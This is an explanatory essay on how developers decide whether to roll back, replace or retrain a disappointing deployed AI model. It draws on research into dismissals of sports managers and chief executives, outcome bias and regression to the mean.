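# Rollback and replacement decisions for deployed AI models after disappointing performance

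## Rollback, replacement and retraining, and how succession research bears on them

A deployed AI model is one that people already rely on, rather than one its developer is still testing internally. Deployed models sometimes disappoint. Users complain that the answers have got worse, or a new version scores below the old one on a standard test. The developer, or an organisation that uses the model in its own work, then has to decide what to do.

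When a deployed model performs disappointingly, its developer can keep it and continue monitoring it, roll it back to an earlier version, replace it with a different model, or retrain it, for instance on newer data. In practice, developers combine these options. For example, they may restore last month's version today and spend the next month retraining the new one.

The options differ in how predictable their results are. A rollback restores an earlier model with a record of real use, including its faults. A replacement is less familiar, since most of what its new users know about it comes from tests or other people's experience. Retraining leaves much of the model as it was, but it can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Even a rollback carries some risk, because the relation between a model's inputs and the right answers may have changed since the old version was last used.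 Engineers call this drift, and restoring an old model does not undo it.

### Weights and harness

What users think of as "the model" has two parts, the weights and the harness. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and they are the model itself. The harness is everything else that shapes what users get: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), default settings, memory, the routing that decides which model answers which request, and the software that serves the answers. A fault in either part looks much the same from outside, and a developer can reverse a change to either one. "Rollback" may therefore mean restoring old weights, or restoring an earlier system prompt without changing the weights.

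The harness can greatly change a model's score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on 500 tasks that involve fixing reported faults in real software. They ran each model in two different scaffolds. A scaffold is the part of the harness that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, with identical weights. Setting the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero cut another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

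DeepSWE-preview is also an example of retraining, because its makers trained an existing model, Qwen3-32B, further on programming. At the temperatures that each model's makers suggest, and in the scaffold used for that further training, the retrained model solved 34.4% of the tasks and the original solved 23.9%. At temperature zero in the same scaffold, the retrained model solved 19.2% and the original 22.3%. Somebody who tested only at zero would have concluded that the retraining had failed and gone back to the older weights, when they should have changed the temperature.

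### Three accounts of what a dismissal does

Organisations faced a similar choice long before AI when deciding whether to dismiss the leader of a disappointing team or company. Succession research is the study of what happens to organisations when their leaders change. Much of it concerns sport, where results are public and frequent and one person is formally responsible for them.

In an early and influential study, *Managerial Succession and Organizational Effectiveness* (1963), Grusky compared the number of manager changes at sixteen professional baseball teams with their final league standings in 1921–41 and 1951–58. Teams with more changes did worse, with a rank correlation between changes and effectiveness of −0.40 in the earlier period and −0.60 in the later one. All eight teams that markedly shortened their managers' tenure between the two periods also fell in the standings.

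Grusky's explanation was a vicious circle. Poor results drive away supporters and money, which builds pressure for a new manager. The new manager then upsets working relationships and morale, and results get worse again. But Grusky wrote that the numbers showed "only the existence of an association, not its cause." The same correlation fits the simpler explanation that bad teams sack managers, which Grusky called the common-sense explanation. Later writers, among them Lago-Peñas (2011), in *Coach Mid-Season Replacement and Team Performance in Professional Soccer*, use "common sense" for a different theory, that replacement helps because a new leader brings fresh ideas or gives the players a jolt.

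One of Grusky's footnotes describes something very like a rollback. Yawkey, the owner of the Boston Red Sox, was a close friend of the team's manager, Mike Higgins, and did not want to dismiss him. When the team did badly, Yawkey gave in to public criticism, replaced Higgins with Billy Jurges, and kept Higgins on as a "troubleshooter". The team continued to do badly under Jurges, and the club rehired Higgins as manager. Grusky also noticed that dismissed managers often found work at other clubs, and suspected that their supposed incompetence was partly a pretext.

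William Gamson and Norman Scotch built a rival theory on that suspicion in 1964, in *Scapegoating in Baseball*. They accepted Grusky's figures but disputed his conclusion. Choi (2013), in *Senior Leadership*, a student monograph from the US Army's staff college, summarizes their argument that a field manager makes day-to-day tactical decisions, while results depend on the players in the short run and the club's recruitment in the long run. Dismissal, on this theory, is ritual scapegoating, in which the club satisfies the fans by removing someone who did not cause the failure. Everyone else at the club has a reason to keep up the belief that the manager matters, since otherwise they would take some of the blame.

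Gamson and Scotch tested this on 22 mid-season dismissals between 1954 and 1961. Eighteen of the teams had got worse over the two weeks before the dismissal, and fifteen did better in the two weeks after it. The apparent benefit shrinks when the comparison starts two weeks before the dismissal, ahead of the final slide. On that measure, thirteen teams improved over the rest of the season and nine declined. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least that favourable would occur about a quarter of the time. Gamson and Scotch likened the dismissals to a rain dance performed during a long drought, when rain is likely anyway. Choi thinks these figures eliminate Grusky's theory, but 22 cases are too few to do that.

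A later study that Choi describes shows that the apparent effect of dismissing a coach depends on which teams are compared. In 1982 M. Craig Brown analysed 26 American football teams over the seasons from 1970 to 1978. After allowing for a team's record in the previous season, he found that a mid-season change of coach was associated with a winning percentage about ten points lower, as the vicious circle would suggest. But teams that had slumped as steeply and kept their coach recovered about as well as those that had dismissed theirs. The ten points seem to have come mostly from the slump that led to the dismissal.

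Researchers still disagree about the effects of replacing managers. Hill (2009), in *The Effect of Frequent Managerial Turnover on Organizational Performance*, found that both changing managers and changing them frequently lowered performance in baseball between 1979 and 2003. In *For What It's Worth*, a study of recent European football, van Ours (2025) sides with those who doubt that changing managers helps.

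The mechanism behind Grusky's circle applies only partly to software, because model weights have no morale to lose. But people and programs are adapted to the model they use, and changing it can break instructions that users spent months refining, so replacement can disrupt even when the new model is better. Scapegoating carries over more fully, since it needs only an audience and a plausible culprit, and a disappointing AI product has both. Strang and Patterson (2014), in *Asymmetries in Experiential and Vicarious Feedback*, found that recent results strongly shape when baseball clubs fire a manager, whereas clubs hiring one look at the whole career. They attribute the difference partly to accountability, because an organisation with bad results of its own has to be seen to respond. A company embarrassed by its chatbot is under much the same pressure.

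A developer has one large advantage over a baseball club because it can test the old and new versions on the same tasks at the same time, while a club cannot play the same game under two managers.

### Outcome bias

Dismissing someone after bad results can be reasonable, but it is a mistake when the people deciding overlook that much of the result was due to chance. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision or a performer by results that luck helped to produce.

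The standard demonstration of outcome bias is Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to read short descriptions of medical decisions and rate each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. The students read this case twice, well apart in the sequence, once with the man surviving and once with him dying. The physician knew the same things in both versions, so the ratings should have matched, but they averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

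A good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points across all the matched pairs. Nearly half the pairs got equal ratings, and many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online and found the bias again.

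Baron and Hershey also explained when outcomes are fair evidence. If the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, a bad outcome is a reasonable hint that the decision was bad. When similar decisions recur, people can also learn about the odds from the outcomes, just as they can gradually learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it.

Both conditions often hold for AI models. Outsiders know little about how a developer tested a release, and a popular model answers so many requests that its record can be very informative. But a hospital that has seen a model fail on four patients is much closer to the students' position. The bias can also affect how people judge the decision afterward. If results improve after a rollback, people will tend to think the rollback was a good decision, though the improvement may owe as much to chance as the slump did.

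### Regression to the mean

After an unusually bad result, performance tends to improve even if nobody does anything. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because part of the bad result was bad luck that is unlikely to repeat.

A little algebra shows how large the effect is. Suppose a developer measures a new version and compares the score with what it expected. The gap has two parts. Call the first T, the amount by which the version's true quality differs from expectation, and the second E, the error in that particular measurement. If the developer measures the same version again, T stays the same and a fresh, unrelated error takes the place of E. The two measurements therefore have only T in common, and their covariance (the extent to which they vary together) equals the variance of T. The best straight-line prediction of the second gap multiplies the first by that covariance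 divided by the variance of a single measurement. Statisticians call this fraction the reliability:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

expected next shortfall = reliability × observed shortfall

Suppose true quality varies across versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement error also has a standard deviation of 2 points. Each variance is 4, so the reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.5. A version that measures 6 points below expectation should measure about 3 below on the next test, even if no one changes it. If both quantities are normally distributed, there is about a 90% chance that the second reading will be higher than the first.

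Suppose the developer had replaced the version after that first reading with one whose true quality was no better. The score would still probably rise by about 3 points, and the replacement would get the credit. If the developer had instead restored a predecessor whose true quality matched expectations, the score would rise by about 6 points, but half of that gain would have happened without any change.

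The same problem is familiar in medicine. Health programmes often enrol the patients with the highest costs or the worst readings. Linden (2013) points out in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* that these patients would probably look better at the next measurement even without a programme, and that evaluators rarely estimate how much of the improvement is due to regression to the mean.

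Regression to the mean also affects unusually high scores. A developer that tests ten candidate versions and releases the one with the best score has probably picked one that was lucky as well as good. Its later scores should be lower, and users may mistake this for a real fall in performance from one version to the next, when in fact the launch score overstated how good the model was.

The example's error of 2 points is a little pessimistic for a test of 500 tasks and probably optimistic for a smaller one. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated each of their tests ten times without changing anything, the scores had standard deviations of up to about 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. The other quantity in the fraction, how much true quality varies between versions, is harder to estimate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*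 (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of the same form for AI agents, with values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and the use of tools. But that ratio compares easy questions with hard ones rather than good versions with bad ones, so it isn't suitable for direct use in the formula above.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the measurement. Averaging four independent runs cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, which raises the reliability in the example to 0.8, and a 6-point shortfall in that average suggests a lasting shortfall of nearly 5 points. However, the runs must be independent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the noise in a test into prediction noise, from randomness in the model's answers, and data noise, from the choice of questions. Rerunning the same questions averages out only the prediction noise. The paper finds that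 prediction noise is typically the larger of the two when a test compares a pair of models, so reruns help, but they can't correct for an unlucky choice of questions.

The formula also assumes that quality varies smoothly, with most versions a little better or worse than expected, but sometimes a software release is broken. If a version measures 30 points below expectation, the formula in the example predicts that 15 of those points will return without a fix, which is absurd when measurement error is around 2 points. A shortfall that size is almost all real, so waiting for the score to recover would be a bad plan. Regression to the mean is mainly a reason for caution when the disappointment is moderate and the evidence is thin.

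### Three questions for each case

The research on dismissals suggests three questions to put to any decision to roll back, replace or retrain a model.

The response should depend on the evidence that prompted the decision. One bad week and a long run of poor scores deserve different responses, as do a test result and a wave of complaints. A safety signal, meaning evidence that a system is causing or could cause harm, also differs from evidence that users are dissatisfied. Acting on thin evidence may be right when waiting could lead to an injury.

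A rollback can remove something that didn't cause the problem. A developer can withdraw a model whose weights were fine when the real fault was a wrong setting in the harness, and the withdrawal will still satisfy the people who were angry. To check the cause directly, the developer can restore only the suspected part, leave everything else alone, and see whether the fault goes away. Much of the public evidence comes from postmortems, published accounts of what went wrong in an incident and why. The company at fault usually writes them, and it has reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

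Scores from before and after a change cannot show whether it helped, because they don't show what would have happened without it. To make that comparison for coaching changes, Brown had to search for football teams that had slumped just as badly but kept their coach. A developer can create the comparison by leaving some users on the disappointing version for the same few weeks, provided that version is safe enough to keep running.

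## Football managers dismissed in mid-season

Professional football clubs change managers often, and many do so mid-season. By early 2026, eight Premier League managers had left their posts that season, according to Opta Analyst (2026), a sports data company's newsletter. Supporters and commentators expect such a change to bring a "new manager bounce", a quick improvement in results.

Football provides evidence about dismissals that businesses rarely do. A team plays about once a week and earns three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a defeat, and nobody can adjust the score to make a team look better. Betting odds record what people expected before each match. Recent seasons also have a measure of how well each team played, regardless of the score.

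### Measuring disappointment

Points alone are a poor guide to how a manager is doing. A club that loses to three strong opponents, dismisses its manager and then meets three weak ones will see its results improve because of the fixture list. Betting odds correct for that. Decimal odds state how much a winning bet of 1 pays back, so dividing 1 by the odds gives a rough probability. The three probabilities for a match add up to a little more than 1, because the bookmaker builds in a profit, and researchers remove the excess by dividing each one by their sum. The points that the odds imply are then:

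bookmaker points = 3 × Pr(win) + Pr(draw)

If a home team has odds of 2.0 to win, 3.5 to draw and 4.0 to lose, those odds convert to probabilities of 48%, 28% and 24%, so the team should earn about 1.72 points from the match on average.

In *Dust in the Wind* (2026), a study of the top Dutch division, van Ours tested whether bookmakers' odds are a fair benchmark. Across 3,758 team-match observations, each additional point expected from the odds was associated with 1.04 additional actual points, statistically indistinguishable from 1. A team's results in its previous three matches did not improve the prediction.

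The measure of play is called expected goals. Analysts use thousands of past shots to estimate how often a shot scores, given its location and angle, the body part used and the kind of pass before it. A chance that players score one time in ten counts as 0.1 expected goals, whoever takes it. Goals are so rare in football that one lucky deflection can decide a match, but a team's expected goals total depends much less on such luck.

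To turn expected goals into points, van Ours assumes that each side's goals follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. If a team's expected goals are λ, the probability that it scores exactly k goals is λᵏe^(−λ) ÷ k!. Multiplying the two teams' probabilities gives the probability of each scoreline. Adding these up separately for wins and draws gives the probability of each result, and the same formula as before converts those into expected points. A team that creates chances worth 2.0 goals and allows chances worth 1.0 would win about 61% of such matches and draw 21%, so it earns about 2.03 expected points even if it loses the actual match 1–0 and gets no real points. Despite their name, expected points describe a match that has already been played, whereas bookmaker points are a forecast made beforehand.

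Van Ours then defines two running totals, both starting from the first match of the season:

points surprise = sum of (actual points − bookmaker points)

performance surprise = sum of (expected points − bookmaker points)

If a club's points surprise is very negative but its performance surprise is near zero, it has played about as well as the odds implied but had poor results. If both are very negative, the team is playing badly. In the Dutch data, PEC Zwolle had 4.75 fewer points than the odds implied when it dismissed John Stegeman after 23 matches of the 2020/21 season, but its expected points were 3.93 higher than the odds implied. When Ajax dismissed Maurice Steijn after nine matches of the 2023/24 season, it was 6.41 below what the odds implied on points and 5.68 below on expected points.

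Some of the gap between points and expected points is due to skill, not luck. Expected goals don't account for who takes the shot, so a team with good finishers will keep scoring more than expected. PSV, the strongest Dutch club of the period, averaged 0.20 points a match more than its expected points over seven seasons, which is too long for a lucky streak. PEC averaged 0.14 fewer over six seasons. At that rate, about 3 of the 8.7 points by which PEC fell short of its expected points under Stegeman were normal for the club.

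### What prompts a dismissal

Van Ours's 2025 study covers 264 manager replacements in the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2017/18 and 2024/25, about one for every three club-seasons. It estimates how the replacement rate depends on the difference between actual and expected points since the start of the season, the points won in the last three matches and the expected points from those matches.

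In every league, dismissal was more likely after a worse points surprise and after fewer points from the last three matches. Recent expected points mattered only in Germany, and only slightly. When van Ours used four matches instead of three, they did not matter in any league. Van Ours concludes that boards are prone to outcome bias, since they respond to recent scores and largely ignore the play that produced them.

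The evidence that boards respond to results more than to the quality of play is stronger in some leagues than in others. In Italy, the estimated effect of an actual point on dismissal was more than ten times that of an expected point, while in France and Germany the two effects were about the same size. In France, the effect of expected points was not statistically significant, but only because its margin of error was wider. French boards may well have considered the quality of play too.

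Dutch boards seem to have given some weight to performance as well as results. *Dust in the Wind* finds that recent points predicted dismissal but recent expected points did not. Over the whole season, however, performance surprise mattered about as much as points surprise. Van Ours suggests that boards react emotionally to the last few scores but are more reflective about the season as a whole, though this explanation is a guess based on 31 dismissals. *Identifying the determinants of soccer coach turnover by competing risks models* (2026), a study of Italy's Serie A, points in a similar direction. It separates sackings from resignations, expired contracts and departures by mutual consent, and finds that sackings are the most sensitive to short-term results, although clubs also distinguish a brief shock from a lasting decline.

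Injuries to opponents' regular starters provide a cleaner test of luck, because no manager controls them. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) studied 149 dismissals in the same five leagues between 2016/17 and 2020/21. For each club, they counted how many regular starters its opponents had been missing through injury so far that season, and subtracted the league median at that stage. A manager whose opponents had been missing about 1.6 more starters (one standard deviation) was 28% less likely to be dismissed on a given matchday.

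Nearly all of this came from bad luck. Boards were more likely to dismiss managers who had kept meeting healthy opponents, but not detectably less likely to dismiss those who had met weakened ones. The effect of bad luck was larger at clubs that stood below their previous season's final position, and at clubs in the relegation places, where finishing the season would send them down a division. It is less clear how luck affected the boards' decisions, because the estimate already controls for the club's share of wins. Luck may have worked partly through draws, which that measure counts as losses.

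If developers behave like football boards, they are most likely to mistake bad luck for a bad model when they are already being criticized.

### Results after a dismissal

Results usually improve after a dismissal. In the five-league study, clubs that replaced an "underperforming" manager earned between 0.24 (France) and 0.42 (Germany) more points a match than before. The label is misleading because it covers clubs that had earned no more than their expected points over their last three matches, which are mostly teams whose results were worse than their play. These clubs, 223 of the 264 cases, could be expected to rebound under any manager through regression to the mean. Among the other 41 clubs, whose results had been better than their play, only the eight German ones improved significantly.

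Despite these gains, the clubs finished the season about as far behind expectations as they were when they dismissed their managers. In England the average points surprise was −4.19 at the dismissal and −4.19 at the end of the season. In the other four leagues it moved by less than a point, and none of the movements was statistically significant. Points per match can rise without closing the gap, because a team that starts earning what the odds predict stops falling further behind but has to beat the odds to catch up.

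Accurate odds would produce an unchanged shortfall whether or not the new managers helped, so the shortfall doesn't support Van Ours's inference that they achieved nothing. Bookmakers set new odds for every match, and they know when a club has changed its manager. If a good appointment raised a team's prospects, the odds would move to reflect it, and the points surprise would not change.

The 2025 version of the study does not compare clubs that dismissed their managers with clubs that slumped as badly but kept theirs. Van Ours has since reported that in the published version, *Outcome bias in managerial decisions* (2026), clubs that kept an underperforming manager improved by a similar amount.

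The Dutch study covers seven seasons and 126 club-seasons, in which clubs replaced 31 managers because of results. For each dismissal, van Ours added together the points surprise and the performance surprise as they stood after the manager's last match. He then searched the same club's other seasons for a moment when the total was within two points of that figure and no dismissal followed. The moment had to fall between the fourth and the thirtieth match, so that there were enough matches on either side to compare. AZ, for instance, dismissed Pascal Jansen after 17 matches of 2023/24 with a combined surprise of −1.68. The club had kept its manager after 16 matches of 2021/22, when the figure was −1.67.

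Clubs earned 0.21 more points a match after dismissing their manager than before. Clubs that kept their manager at a matched moment earned 0.38 more afterwards, but the difference between the two gains is not statistically significant. Adjusting for the strength of opponents narrows it to 0.27 against 0.34, and matching on points surprise alone gives 0.31 for the clubs that kept their manager. The clubs that dismissed their manager did not gain more points than the clubs that waited in any of these comparisons. Expected points, which reflect the quality of play, rose by only 0.05 a match after a dismissal. This suggests that the clubs had already been playing better than their results, and that the results mostly caught up.

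The sample is too small to support Van Ours's claim that the two effects are "identical in magnitude". In a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures, the effect of dismissal ranges from about 0.45 points a match worse than waiting to about 0.12 points better. A gain of 0.12 points a match adds up to about two points over half a season (17 matches), which can be enough to avoid relegation. The Dutch data are therefore evidence against a large benefit from dismissal, but they don't rule out a small one.

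The matching has other weaknesses. Nine of the 31 dismissals have no match, and seven of those nine were at clubs more than seven points down on the combined measure. The worst was Willem II, at −18.09. The unmatched dismissals still count toward the average gain of 0.21, even though there is nothing to compare them with. Some pairs also come from different points in the season. PSV dismissed Mark van Bommel after 17 games, but the moment used for comparison came after 29 games of another season, leaving only five in which to measure a recovery. A board that keeps its manager may also know something that isn't in the data, such as that three injured players are due back.

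In *Special ones*, a much larger and more precise study, Bryson, Buraimo and colleagues (2024) examined 1,327 dismissals in the top two divisions of France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2000/01 to 2014/15. They compared these with all the periods in which a club kept its manager, giving more weight to periods that resembled the run-up to a dismissal rather than pairing individual cases. They adjusted the weights until the two groups closely matched on recent form, performance relative to betting odds, league position, and the manager's age, experience and time at the club.

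Over the next 20 matches, clubs that had dismissed their manager earned 0.002 fewer points a match than the weighted comparison group, with a standard error of 0.011. An average benefit of more than about 0.02 points a match, or 0.4 points over the 20 matches, is therefore unlikely. Hidden differences between the groups remain possible, but the sample is large enough to detect quite a modest effect.

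Bryson and colleagues also plot average points before and after a dismissal. Points fall in the weeks beforehand, then return to roughly their old level and stay there. Economists call this pattern the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed in 1978 that people's earnings had usually fallen just before they entered job-training programmes.

The result looks more favourable if one counts only the clubs whose new manager lasted at least 20 matches. They gained 0.075 points a match, or 1.5 points over 20 matches. But clubs keep managers who win, so the gain is partly due to selection, and Bryson and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. About a third of all managers in their data had left by the twentieth match. A developer could similarly overestimate the benefit of replacing models if it counted only the replacements still in service.

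Most other studies find a small average effect or none. *Usefulness of Dismissing and Changing the Coach in Professional Soccer* (Heuer, Müller and colleagues, 2011) found basically no effect in Germany from dismissing coaches during the season or changing them between seasons. Sousa and colleagues reviewed 24 studies in *Effects of changing the head coach on soccer team's performance*, of which some reported small short-term gains and the rest reported none.

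### Evidence for a real effect

An average effect close to zero could conceal some dismissals that helped and others that did harm. Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, used expected goals to classify a dismissal as "wise" if the team had been playing badly, or "unwise" if it had played acceptably but been unlucky. Wise dismissals improved later performance compared with clubs in the same position that had kept their manager, but unwise ones did not.

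This is the most useful finding in the football research for anyone making a similar decision, because the board could have checked the expected goals before it acted. It is also compatible with the near-zero average in Bryson and colleagues, whose weights include results and odds but not expected goals, so that their average mixes the two kinds of dismissal. Van Ours's Dutch matching also mixes them, since a combined surprise of −6 can come from bad play or bad luck. However, the distinction between wise and unwise dismissals is only as reliable as expected goals, and a club with poor finishers may look unlucky when it is just not very good. I would want to see the result repeated on more recent seasons before relying on its size.

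Without a replication, the safest interpretation is that a board can judge better from the quality of play than from results whether changing the manager might help.

The evidence for a bounce in the first few matches is weaker. Lago-Peñas found that Spanish teams did better just after a change of coach, but the advantage disappeared when the comparison covered 10, 15 or 20 matches on each side of the change. *The effect of mid-season coach turnover on running match performance* reports that in Poland's top division, results and the players' running both improved, then fell back after about five games. The short-lived gain could come from players briefly trying harder for a new coach, or from regression to the mean.

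Bryson and colleagues used a comparison group and found at most a small improvement, about 0.05 points a match over the first three matches. The effect was only marginally significant, and it was not significant when they compared each team only with itself. They also cite a Danish study that found improvement only in home matches and a German one in which the improvement came mainly from away matches. There is no obvious reason why a new manager would help at home in Denmark and away in Germany, so chance may explain at least one of these results.

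American baseball provides better evidence that changing managers can improve results by more than regression to the mean would. In *Maybe The New-Manager Bounce Is Real After All*, Paine (2026) looked at teams since the mid-1990s that changed managers before their hundredth game. Paine used each team's Elo rating, a running measure of strength that rises with wins and falls with defeats, to estimate how many games it should have won. In the first month after the change, the teams won 47.2% of their games, against an expected 46.6%. Over the rest of the season they won 47.9%, against an expected 45.8%, a difference of roughly a win and a half.

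The surplus disappears if the expectation is based on each team's preseason rating. Paine prefers the rating at the time of the change, which reflects the team's performance since then. But a slump caused partly by bad luck lowers that rating too far, so some of the later surplus may just reflect an expectation that was too low. Paine also left out teams that went on to a third manager, which removes some failed appointments.

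A new manager might also change how players work without changing results much. Henriques Pereira, Dietl and colleagues (2025), in *New brooms sweep clean, old brooms know the corners*, followed 1,284 German Bundesliga players over seven seasons. They report that players put in more effort under a new manager, presumably to impress, but the quality of their work fell because the manager did not yet know who was best at what. Both effects were weaker or absent when the new manager came from inside the club.

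If the two effects roughly cancel out, that would explain why team results barely change. To isolate the effect of a replacement, the study uses short-term results relative to expectations as an instrument, a variable that should affect the players' performance only by making a replacement more likely. But these results may not meet that condition, because teams also tend to recover from a run of bad results under the same manager.

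### Why boards dismiss managers anyway

Clubs keep paying for dismissals that do little on average, partly because of how other people judge the board. Van Ours points out that a board that replaces its manager looks wise if results improve, and is seen to have at least tried if they don't. If it keeps the manager, it takes the blame when results get worse, and hardly anyone notices when they get better. Dismissal is therefore the safer choice for the board whatever it does for the team, an explanation close to the scapegoating theory.

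A club can also have a sound reason to gamble on a successor who is no better on average. In *Dust in the Wind*, van Ours shows this with a simple model adapted from work on how clubs hire managers. Every manager has an ability μ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The club knows its current manager's ability but not a newcomer's, and changing managers costs nothing. A manager whose ability is below a minimum, c, is worth nothing, perhaps because the club is relegated, and any other manager is worth μ.

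A newcomer's expected value is the average of these payoffs. Abilities below c contribute nothing, so it is the integral of μ from c to 1:

expected value of a newcomer = (1 − c²) ÷ 2

The club should keep its manager if μ is at least as large as this and also at least c. In other words, it should dismiss any manager whose ability is below:

max{c, (1 − c²) ÷ 2}

| Minimum ability, c | Expected value of a newcomer | Dismiss if ability is below |
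|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

With no minimum, the rule is to dismiss anyone worse than the average newcomer. At c = 0.2 the club should be slightly more patient. A newcomer now has a one-in-five chance of being worthless, which lowers the expected value to (1 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.48, so a manager of ability 0.49 keeps the job despite being below average. (The paper misprints the intermediate step here, but its answer is right.)

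At c = 0.6, the club should replace a manager of ability 0.55, even though a newcomer will probably be less able. The current manager is not good enough to save the club, so keeping them is worth nothing. A newcomer has a 40% chance of reaching 0.6, and those who do have an average ability of 0.8, so the gamble is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The rule switches from patience to gambling where c equals (1 − c²) ÷ 2, at about 0.41.

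This account describes a club facing relegation well, but it justifies fewer dismissals than boards may want. It assumes that the club knows its manager's ability, and the research on luck suggests that boards often misjudge it. Suppose c is 0.6 and the manager's true ability is 0.65, but after some unlucky defeats the board estimates it at 0.55. Dismissing him then gives up a value of 0.65 for a gamble worth 0.32. There is also little evidence that such gambles succeed in practice. In a brief check, Bryson and colleagues found that changing the coach did not predict whether a club was relegated.

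For AI models, the minimum corresponds to the performance below which a system is useless, such as the accuracy a hospital needs before it can act on an alarm. Testing candidates first improves the gamble. If a developer's tests caught every candidate below 0.6, the expected value of a replacement would rise from 0.32 to 0.8.

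## Chief executives dismissed after poor results

Company boards, like football boards, decide whether to dismiss a leader after poor results, but they usually have weaker evidence. Companies publish results quarterly at most, bookmakers don't set odds on those results, and share prices also move with interest rates, fuel costs and other things a chief executive doesn't control. Most of the research covers large, publicly traded American companies.

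### Allowing for the industry

Economists' usual advice to boards is relative performance evaluation, which means subtracting whatever hit the whole industry before judging the chief executive. Jenter and Kanaan (2006), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, explain the reasoning with a model in which a company's performance has three parts:

performance = chief executive's ability + company's own luck + industry shock

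The board sees only the total, but it can also see how rival companies did. If there are many rivals, their differences in ability and luck roughly cancel out, and their average performance reveals the industry shock. Once the board has subtracted that, it is left with ability plus the company's own luck. The share to attribute to ability is the reliability from the formula for regression to the mean, with ability in place of true quality and the company's own luck in place of measurement error:

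estimated ability = reliability × (company's performance − industry average)

Suppose ability and luck vary equally, so the reliability is 0.5. If a company's shares fall 30% in a year when its rivals' fall 20%, the board should conclude that the chief executive did about 5 percentage points worse than an average one would have. The conclusion should be the same if the shares rise 10% while the rivals' rise 20%. A board that reasons this way is no more likely to dismiss its chief executive in a bad year for the industry than in a good one.

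Jenter and Kanaan (2015) report that boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's industry does badly. They collected 3,365 changes of chief executive at American companies between 1993 and 2009, and classed 875 of them as forced. They estimated how closely companies' share returns follow those of their industry, then split each company's return into a part due to the industry and a part specific to the company. The probability of a forced departure was twice as high when the industry part was at the 10th percentile as when it was at the 90th.

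Boards made some allowance for industry performance when deciding whether to dismiss chief executives, but not enough. In one of the robustness tests that Jenter and Kanaan published online, a percentage point of return due to the industry had about 60% as much effect on dismissals as a percentage point due to the company itself.

Two explanations could make the pattern reasonable, but the evidence gives them little support. First, in an industry with few competitors, a chief executive's decisions can affect every company's results, so they are partly responsible for the industry's performance. But the effect was also large at companies that made up less than 1% of their industry, which are too small to have that influence. Second, hard times may reveal more about a chief executive's ability. The effect should then be larger for recent appointees, because the board has the most to learn about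 them, but Jenter and Kanaan found no sign of that.

They also found that the industry's fortunes mattered mainly for chief executives who were already doing worse than their rivals. In a recession, a chief executive who is beating the competition can point this out to the board, but one who is trailing has no such defence. In a boom, rising profits can hide a trailing chief executive's poor performance. Boards that ignore the industry's fortunes may therefore be more prone to keep weak chief executives in good years than to dismiss able ones in bad years.

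Lin Li and three colleagues defend boards' behaviour with newer data, from 1993 to 2019. Tong (2024), one of the four, summarizes their case in *CEO turnovers due to poor industry performances*. Forced departures depended more on the company's own returns in industry downturns, and more on the industry's returns in upturns. A company's own returns also seem to be most informative in downturns, because share prices then move together about 30% less than in booms. That is a good reason for boards to pay less attention to a company's own returns in a boom, but not obviously a reason to judge the chief executive by the industry's returns instead.

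### Whether the industry effect is real

The main rebuttal is that the effect comes from how Jenter and Kanaan measured departures and performance. In *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015) assembled 60,816 company-years from 1991 to 2007. They defined dismissal in three ways: almost any change of chief executive, a departure with a severance payment, or a departure the press described as forced. They also measured share returns in three ways: raw figures, logarithms (which reduce the influence of extreme years) and percentile ranks.

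In all nine combinations, chief executives were more likely to leave after their own company had done badly. The industry's performance mattered in only one, which combined press descriptions with raw returns and was the closest to Jenter and Kanaan's method. That effect disappeared when Fee and colleagues switched to a simpler statistical model.

Press reports may be a poor measure of how often boards dismiss chief executives. Reporters may be more likely to write that a chief executive was "ousted" when the company or its industry is in trouble, so a slump could raise the number of reported dismissals even if boards dismiss no more people. Press reports also seem to miss most dismissals. Only about 1% of chief executives a year left in a departure that the press called forced, while at larger companies nearly 5% a year left with severance pay. Departing chief executives under 60 were no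 more likely to find another top job if the press had not described them as forced out than if it had.

Jenter has since produced evidence that supports part of this objection. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, estimated how often chief executives leave when performance is good and attributed departures above that rate to poor performance. By this measure, poor performance causes close to half of all departures, though earlier researchers had classed only about 20% as forced. An estimated 41% of departures labelled voluntary were due to performance.

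Fee and colleagues also showed that raw returns can mislead. They simulated departures 1,000 times under a rule that made boards ignore the industry, then analysed the results with raw returns. In the simulations based on all departures, the test falsely detected an industry effect about 26% of the time, rather than the expected 5%.

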